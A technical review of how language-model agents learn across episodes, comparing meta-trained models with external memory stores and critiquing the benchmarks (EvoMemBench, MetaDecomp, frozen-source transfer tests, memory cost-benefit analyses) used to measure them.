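| Model | Record kept | Average score | Learning gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | All episodes | 48.0 | +16.9 |
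| Kimi K3 | Current episode only | 31.9 | +0.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | All episodes | 48.2 | +11.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Current episode only | 36.6 | −5.1 |

Removing earlier episodes eliminated the improvement but left recall within the current episode intact. This is the language-model version of clearing an agent's state at each reset, but it is easier to interpret because a language model without its history is in the same position as on a first attempt.

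Newer models also improved over the episodes without LaMer or ORBIT. In a coding tool that gave them access to files, GPT-6 Astra gained 23.8 points and Claude Opus 5.5 gained 23.0. A test of meta-training on a small model should therefore include a strong current model for comparison.

Li and colleagues' results also qualify LaMer's finding about reflections. Kimi K3 averaged 48.0 with the full record and 40.4 with written lessons, while Claude Opus 5 scored about the same with either. In some games, agents turned one failure into a general rule and then avoided actions that would have worked. LaMer trains the model to write reflections that help in the next attempt, but these agents had no such training, which may explain the difference.

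*Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) examines agents that adapt a small set of added weights as well as their context. On software-repair tasks, one such agent succeeded 43.8% of the time with both, 32.1% with only the new weights and 23.6% with only the context. The agent had already seen these tasks while adapting, so the scores may reflect memorisation and do not measure transfer to new tasks.

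### Changing the layout

A tester can separate memory of a layout from knowledge of a rule by changing the layout between episodes and keeping the rule the same. Li and colleagues did this with a set of their games, changing things like the characters, objects or map. They compared the average improvement per episode in these games with the improvement in a version where nothing changed.

| Model | Same layout | New layout each episode |
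|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 4.10 | 3.51 |
| Kimi K3 | 4.19 | 3.31 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 3.16 | 3.57 |
| GPT-5.6-SOL | 3.72 | 1.78 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.90 | 2.23 |

Claude Sonnet 5 improved fastest when the layout stayed the same but lost more than half of that improvement when the layout changed. In a game about pleasing a series of bosses, Sonnet tested each new boss's preferences from the beginning, while Claude Opus 5 applied a rule it had learned from earlier bosses. The software around the model also matters, since GPT-5.6-SOL lost about half its improvement in the coding tool used for this table but none in Codex, OpenAI's own tool.

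A test with a fixed layout can therefore greatly overstate how well an agent learns rules. *LatentGym* gives some evidence of how well trained agents do this, because its puzzles change within a sequence while a hidden pattern stays the same. *LatentGym* trained Qwen3-8B on sequences from three games and tested it on a fourth, repeating this with each of four games as the test. Total reward was on average 14% higher than the original model's. In number guessing, training raised the score on the last puzzle of a sequence from 0.18 to 0.32, but this was still 9% lower than the score on the first puzzle.

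These gains are much smaller than ORBIT's on Mastermind, although both used a Qwen3 model of the same size. One likely reason is that ORBIT's agent could reuse facts about the same code, while the *LatentGym* agent had to infer a pattern from different puzzles. The training games also differed, so the comparison cannot confirm this explanation. The *LatentGym* test did not include a model trained on single puzzles from the same three games, which would show how much of the gain came from better play alone.

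*LatentGym* also separates collecting useful information from using it. One agent plays the first K puzzles, then a different agent takes over with the full record and plays the rest. In number guessing, the researchers compared a model trained on sequences with one trained on single puzzles. When the sequence-trained model took over, the score on the remaining puzzles was 13% to 30% higher than when the other model did, depending on K and on which model had played first. When the sequence-trained model played first instead, the score on the remaining puzzles was 0.7% to 17.4% higher. Training on sequences had mainly taught the model to use what was already in its context. The balance differed in other games. Careful exploration has less to add in number guessing because almost any successful play reveals the recurring numbers.

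## Testing stored memory in language-model agents

LaMer and ORBIT train a model's weights so that it makes better use of earlier attempts. Many language-model agents instead leave the weights fixed and store notes, past trajectories or written procedures externally, for example in a database or a folder of text files. *From Storage to Experience* (Luo, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines agent memory as a repository of this kind and describes three levels of processing: keeping the raw record, correcting and condensing it, and drawing general rules from many records.

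### Experience without an outer loop

ReasoningBank is a typical store of the third kind. According to *Memory Tax* (He, Zhoubian and colleagues, 2026), a model writes general strategies based on both its successes and failures, and the agent looks up strategies from similar tasks when it starts a new one. Another method, Memᵖ, stores step-by-step workflows.

These agents have an inner loop in a loose sense, because past data changes what they do next. They have no outer loop, because people wrote the prompts that tell the model what to record and how to use it, and nobody trained those prompts or the model's weights on how well the agent did after reading its notes. The agent can still improve from task to task because its notes remain when the environment resets or a new task begins, so such improvement is not evidence of meta-training.

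Suppose an agent finishes a trial of the corridor game and stores the note "red means left". If it follows that note in every later trial, it scores 3 in half of them and 0 in the rest, averaging 1.5. The note "the first turn reveals the rule" would let it average 2.5. A fixed prompt may produce either note, but meta-training would favour the second because it leads to higher scores later, just as LaMer's training favours reflections that do so.

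Mem-T and Memory-R2, which He and colleagues also tested, use reinforcement learning to teach a model how to write, update and read its notes.

### MetaDecomp, a border case

Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *MetaDecomp*, present their agent as meta-learning with two loops, although neither loop changes any weights. It works as follows:

1. The agent attempts training tasks of related types, such as cleaning an object and putting it away.
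2. From the fully successful episodes, a language model draws up a list of progress conditions, such as whether the agent is holding the object and whether the object is clean.
3. The model stores procedures that lead from one combination of conditions to another. Each procedure is a graph that shows which operations must come first.
4. When the model adds a condition to the list, it returns to the old records and sorts the procedures again. Once cleanliness is on the list, for example, "clean it, then place it" and "place it" no longer start from the same state.
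5. At test time the store is frozen. The agent uses it to improve a first plan, then acts and revises the plan if progress stalls.

The first four steps are the outer loop and the last is the inner loop. The store corresponds to MAML's learned starting point. But MAML adjusts that starting point to raise the return after adaptation, while MetaDecomp's outer loop uses a language model to summarise what worked. The researchers use scores only for selection. They admit only complete successes to the store and keep the version that does best on validation tasks. This selection is a coarse kind of optimisation, so the store can fairly be called "meta-learned", but the method is not meta-reinforcement learning in the usual sense. The agent also gets only one attempt at each test task, so its scores don't measure adaptation across episodes.

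With the small model Qwen3-4B, MetaDecomp succeeded 86.3% of the time on 134 new household tasks in ALFWorld, of the same six types as in training. ReAct, an agent that reasons and acts without a memory store, succeeded 69.4% of the time. MPO, a separate planner that supplies MetaDecomp's first plans, reached 79.9%, so a good part of the lead over ReAct came from those plans. But MetaDecomp still reached 85.1%, in a single run, when it learned and ran with plans made by its own model instead.

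A better control is the same agent with an empty store. With Qwen3.5-9B, MetaDecomp averaged 69.5 out of 100 on ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments, and 54.6 when its store was empty. The empty version also skipped the step that rewrites the first plan, so the 14.9-point gap combines the effects of the store and the extra planning. When the researchers removed that step but let the agent consult the store later, the score in a single run fell from 72.2 to 56.9.

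### EvoMemBench

MetaDecomp's main tests measure one use of stored memory. *EvoMemBench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covers four uses, classified by how long the information must last and what it is about. "Knowledge" means facts, rules and preferences that help the agent answer questions. "Execution" means progress, tool outputs and routines that help it act. The earlier division into declarative and procedural memory did not separate how long information lasts from what it is about.

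| Setting | Test material | What happens to the store |
|---|---|---|
| In-episode knowledge | 1,200 questions about information that arrives in blocks | Starts empty and clears after each episode |
| In-episode execution | 200 multi-turn tasks with software tools | Starts empty and clears after each episode |
| Cross-episode knowledge | 884 questions in 120 groups, each with its own background text | Stays for the whole group, then clears |
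| Cross-episode execution | 200 tool tasks, 270 web searches and 200 household tasks | Stays for a group of related tasks, or is frozen to test transfer |

An "episode" here is one attempt at one item, and the items in a group differ. The cross-episode settings therefore test whether experience helps on related tasks, not whether an agent improves on a second attempt at the same task.

The benchmark compares 15 memory methods, all running on the model DeepSeek-V3.2. Three retrieve stored passages, two compress recent history, four maintain general long-term notes, five store procedures or strategies, and one revises the design of its own memory. Not every method suits every setting. The benchmark also tests DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5-mini and Gemini-3-Flash without a memory store.

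### Memory within one episode

On the knowledge questions, several stores helped DeepSeek-V3.2 find facts. On one set about long chat histories, it answered 32.3% correctly without a store and 52.0% with Mem0, which extracts facts and updates them. But every store made it worse at using corrected facts. On the simpler of two such tests, it scored 65% without a store and at most 54% with one. Gemini-3-Flash, which read the full text, scored 96%.

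The execution tasks come closer to testing recall alone. Wang, Zhang and colleagues rewrote the requests so that later ones refer to earlier ones with phrases like "that order", which the agent can interpret only if it remembers the details. They also varied the context limit. When the text exceeded the limit, the program cut the oldest history and kept the current request and whatever the store supplied. Lowering the limit works like lowering K in the recall tests described earlier, although a fixed limit does not guarantee that the relevant event has left the context in every task.

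| Context limit (tokens) | No store | Average of 15 methods | Best method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16K | 28.5% | 32.6% | 43.0% (ReasoningBank) |
| 32K | 35.5% | 38.6% | 49.5% (ReasoningBank) |
| 64K | 45.3% | 48.2% | 53.1% (Agent Workflow Memory) |
| 128K | 39.5% | 40.2% | 48.0% (ReasoningBank) |

The best method added 14.5 points at 16K and 8.5 at 128K, which supports the paper's conclusion that stores help most when the context is short. The average gains follow the same pattern but are much smaller, at 4.1 and 0.7 points. At 128K, six of the methods did worse than having no store. Picking the best of 15 methods after the test favours whichever one was lucky, and with 200 tasks the standard error of a single score is about 3.5 points. But ReasoningBank led at three of the four context limits, so luck is unlikely to explain all of its gain.

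The 64K row is not comparable with the others. Each of the four tool domains has 50 tasks, so a success rate must be a multiple of 2%. But in the vehicle-control domain, DeepSeek-V3.2 scores 73.2% at 64K, compared with 40% at 32K and 44% at 128K. The 64K row probably contains a different measure, such as partial progress.

ReasoningBank's success is surprising because it was designed to carry strategies between tasks. Here it began every episode empty, so anything useful in it came from earlier in the same episode. Compression often removed details the agent needed, such as the exact values it had given a tool. Both compression methods did worse than no memory store at 16K, the context length at which a store should have helped most.

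### Hard questions and regression to the mean

In the cross-episode knowledge setting, each group of questions shares a background text, such as the rules of an unfamiliar system. The text contains the knowledge that each question requires, so an agent without a memory store can also answer. A store can add only what the agent learned from earlier questions in the group. Thirteen of the 15 methods apply to this setting.

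| Agent | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2, no store | 52.1% | 12.6% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, average of 13 stores | 46.0% | 12.9% | 7.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, best store in each column | 50.0% | 16.5% | 13.0% |
| GPT-5-mini, no store | 60.8% | 21.6% | 14.4% |

Wang, Zhang and colleagues conclude that memory helps on difficult tasks and can hurt on easy ones. But they sorted the groups into easy, medium and hard by DeepSeek-V3.2's scores without a store, then used the same model as the baseline. Some of its right and wrong answers must have been due to luck. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of answering each question correctly. If a tester labels the questions it missed "hard" and the rest "easy", its scores on the two groups are 0% and 100% by construction. On a second run, the same model would score about 50% on each group. This regression to the mean could account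 for part of both reported effects.

The averages fit that explanation well. Compared with using no store, the 13 methods scored 6.1 points lower on the easy groups, 7.1 points higher on the hard ones and about the same on the medium ones. However, the same pattern would appear if stores really did help on hard questions and hurt on easy ones, so these results cannot distinguish the two explanations. A second run of DeepSeek-V3.2 without a store could distinguish them, if the first run were used to set the difficulty and the second as the baseline.

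The best average on hard questions, 13.0%, is also fragile because it depends heavily on one small category. ACE, a method that keeps a playbook of lessons and updates it after each task, achieved this score. The overall figures weight four question categories equally, but one has only nine hard questions, of which ACE answered three correctly. Without that category, ACE's average on hard questions would be 6.3%.

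### Transfer to other tasks

Stores gave clearer gains on cross-episode execution. In the vehicle-control domain, DeepSeek-V3.2 succeeded on 36% of tasks without a store and on 88% when a simple keyword search supplied similar past cases. By average rank, the best kind of store was retrieval for tools, general notes for web search and stored procedures for household tasks. Results varied a lot within these averages. The best single method for household tasks was A-MEM, which keeps linked general notes. ACE raised success on several types of household task but cut it from 60.7% to 21.4% on cooling an object and putting it away.

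Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested transfer by building a memory store in one environment, freezing it and using it in another. Experience from one tool domain usually helped in the next, while transfer between types of household task was less consistent and more often neutral or harmful. They suggest that tool domains share procedures, such as checking the current state before a call and verifying the result afterwards. Household tasks differ more in the steps they need.

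MetaDecomp's results support this explanation. A store built from pick-and-place tasks lowered success on all five other types of household task. Success on cooling tasks fell from 71.4% with an empty store to 50.8%. The stored procedure has no cooling step, so it may lead the agent to put the object down too early. Stores built from cleaning, cooling and heating tasks raised success on pick-and-place tasks from 87.5% to between 91.7% and 100%, because they contain all the steps those tasks require.

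Wang, He and colleagues then tested a store of household procedures on 480 tasks from eight other benchmarks. Before looking at the results, they had a language model rate how much of each task the stored procedures covered.

| Coverage | Tasks | Solved with the store hidden | Solved with the store visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 83 | 56 | 66 |
| Partial | 265 | 186 | 178 |
| Low | 132 | 36 | 37 |

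They conclude that partly relevant procedures do harm. Eight tasks out of 265 in a single run are weak evidence for that. The household results are stronger evidence because they come from three evaluations and some of the drops are large.

A growing store can also make an agent worse at tasks it already does well. When MetaDecomp learned the six household task types one after another in a single store, its success rate at examining an object under a lamp fell from 96.3% just after it learned that type to 75.9% at the end, below the 90.7% it achieved with an empty store. Its final average across all six types was still about three percentage points higher than with an empty store.

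### The frozen-source protocol

If a store keeps changing during a transfer test, a good score may come from the old experience or from earlier test tasks. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Disuse*, separate the two with a frozen-source protocol:

1. The agent gains experience in a source domain, such as ALFWorld.
2. The tester saves a snapshot of its memory.
3. Before each task in the target domain, such as ScienceWorld, the tester restores the snapshot and clears the agent's working files.
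4. The agent can read and write during the task, but the tester discards the changes afterwards.

Source experience and recall within the current task can both help, but nothing from one target task carries over to the next. In *EvoMemBench*'s transfer test, by contrast, the store cannot change even during a task.

Zeng and colleagues compared this with a continuous test, in which memory builds up over the target tasks. They ran the continuous test twice, starting once with an empty memory and once with the memory from ALFWorld. The table gives average progress on ScienceWorld. Hippocam, their agent, repeatedly condenses its history and can look up the uncondensed version. "Plain" is the same language model with no memory mechanism.

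| Agent | Snapshot restored before each task | Continuous, empty at start | Continuous, ALFWorld memory at start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 48.8% | – | – |
| Hippocam | 78.9% | 55.9% | 75.1% |
| ACE | 62.7% | 52.5% | 66.5% |
| ReasoningBank | 53.3% | 48.6% | 37.4% |
| A-Mem | 42.1% | 73.9% | 65.9% |

A-Mem's results show why both tests are necessary. It made good use of experience within ScienceWorld, but its memories from ALFWorld's household tasks left it below Plain. It scored 65.9% on the continuous test with ALFWorld memory, and anyone who ran only that test might have attributed the score to transfer. ReasoningBank did slightly better than Plain with the snapshot but much worse when it added new notes to the old ones, so the old and new notes may have interfered with each other.

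Hippocam also organises its work within a task, so not all of its 30.1-point lead over Plain is transfer. The right control would be Hippocam with its memory emptied before every task. The closest available figure is 55.9%, from the continuous test that began with an empty memory, and it suggests that most of the lead comes from the household experience. These are single runs, and the agents used different amounts of computation. The benefit also depends on which domains the agents move between. When they went from answering questions to checking factual claims, all the frozen-source scores were between 55.8% and 61.8%, close to Plain's 59.3%.

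The protocol would also test cross-episode adaptation if the tester gave the agent several episodes on each target task and restored the snapshot only when the task changed.

### Cost against benefit

Comparing a store with no memory still leaves open whether the processing was worthwhile, since an agent could just search its raw history. He and colleagues therefore use plain retrieval as their reference: the agent finds the most relevant passages or past trajectories and puts them in its context unchanged. The "memory benefit" is the share of questions that the store gets right and retrieval gets wrong, and the "memory tax" is the reverse. It follows that

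score with the store − score with retrieval = benefit − tax

For example, a memory store called SimpleMem scored 73.6% on questions about long chat histories, while retrieval scored 77.6%. The tax was 12.0 points, so the 4.0-point gap implies a benefit of 8.0 points.

He and colleagues tested 11 stores on three sets of questions about past conversations and other records, with three language models. Only nine of the 99 scores were higher than those of retrieval that could search twice. Mem-T and Memory-R2, whose procedures are trained, accounted for three of the nine, so training did not reliably solve the problem. Some of the losses happen when the model writes its notes. For example, one user said that 500 points at a shop earned a $5 discount, and the stored note mentioned the offer but left out the amount. In other cases, the note keeps the fact in a form that a search is less likely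 to find. Letting SimpleMem also search the original conversations raised its score to 82.8% and cut the tax to 5.2 points.

The same comparison works for agents that store experience of tasks. Using the small model Qwen3.5-4B, He et al. built the stores on training tasks and froze them for the test. The table gives scores, with thousands of tokens per task in brackets. These counts include a share of the tokens used to build the store. AppWorld involves writing code that operates everyday apps, and τ²-Bench simulates customer service.

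| Method | ALFWorld | WebShop | AppWorld | τ²-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 52.2 (76) | 45.9 (9) | 12.5 (278) | 61.0 (154) |
| Plain retrieval | 73.1 (235) | 38.4 (37) | 22.6 (340) | 69.0 (395) |
| ReasoningBank | 62.7 (254) | 34.3 (40) | 14.3 (384) | 51.0 (382) |
| Memᵖ | 76.1 (238) | 44.5 (38) | 14.3 (317) | 62.0 (396) |
| G-Memory | 73.9 (260) | 39.5 (65) | 22.6 (389) | 78.0 (424) |
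| SkillPro | 47.0 (1,226) | 42.5 (298) | 10.7 (662) | 55.0 (1,334) |

On ALFWorld, Memᵖ beat the agent without memory by 23.9 points, but plain retrieval beat that agent by 20.9 points with about the same number of tokens as Memᵖ. The three-point difference between Memᵖ and retrieval is four tasks out of 134. The WebShop results show why a tester should compare a memory store with both plain retrieval and no memory. Three of the stores beat retrieval there, but the agent did best without memory, at a quarter of the cost or less.

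ReasoningBank, the best method on *EvoMemBench*'s tool tasks at most context limits, did worse than plain retrieval in all four of these environments. Among other differences between the tests, on the tool tasks it worked within single episodes and ran on a much larger model, which may have written better strategies. He et al. found that scores for stores of conversations vary with the model that writes the notes. A result for a store therefore applies to a particular combination of store, model and task.

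Whether a store is worth building also depends on how often the agent will use it. On ALFWorld with Qwen3-4B, MetaDecomp used 53,800 tokens per task, 3,420 fewer than ReAct, but learning its store took 23 million tokens, or about 172,000 for each of the 134 test tasks. MetaDecomp would use fewer tokens than ReAct overall only after about 6,700 tasks, so in a shorter deployment the reason to build the store would be its higher success rate.
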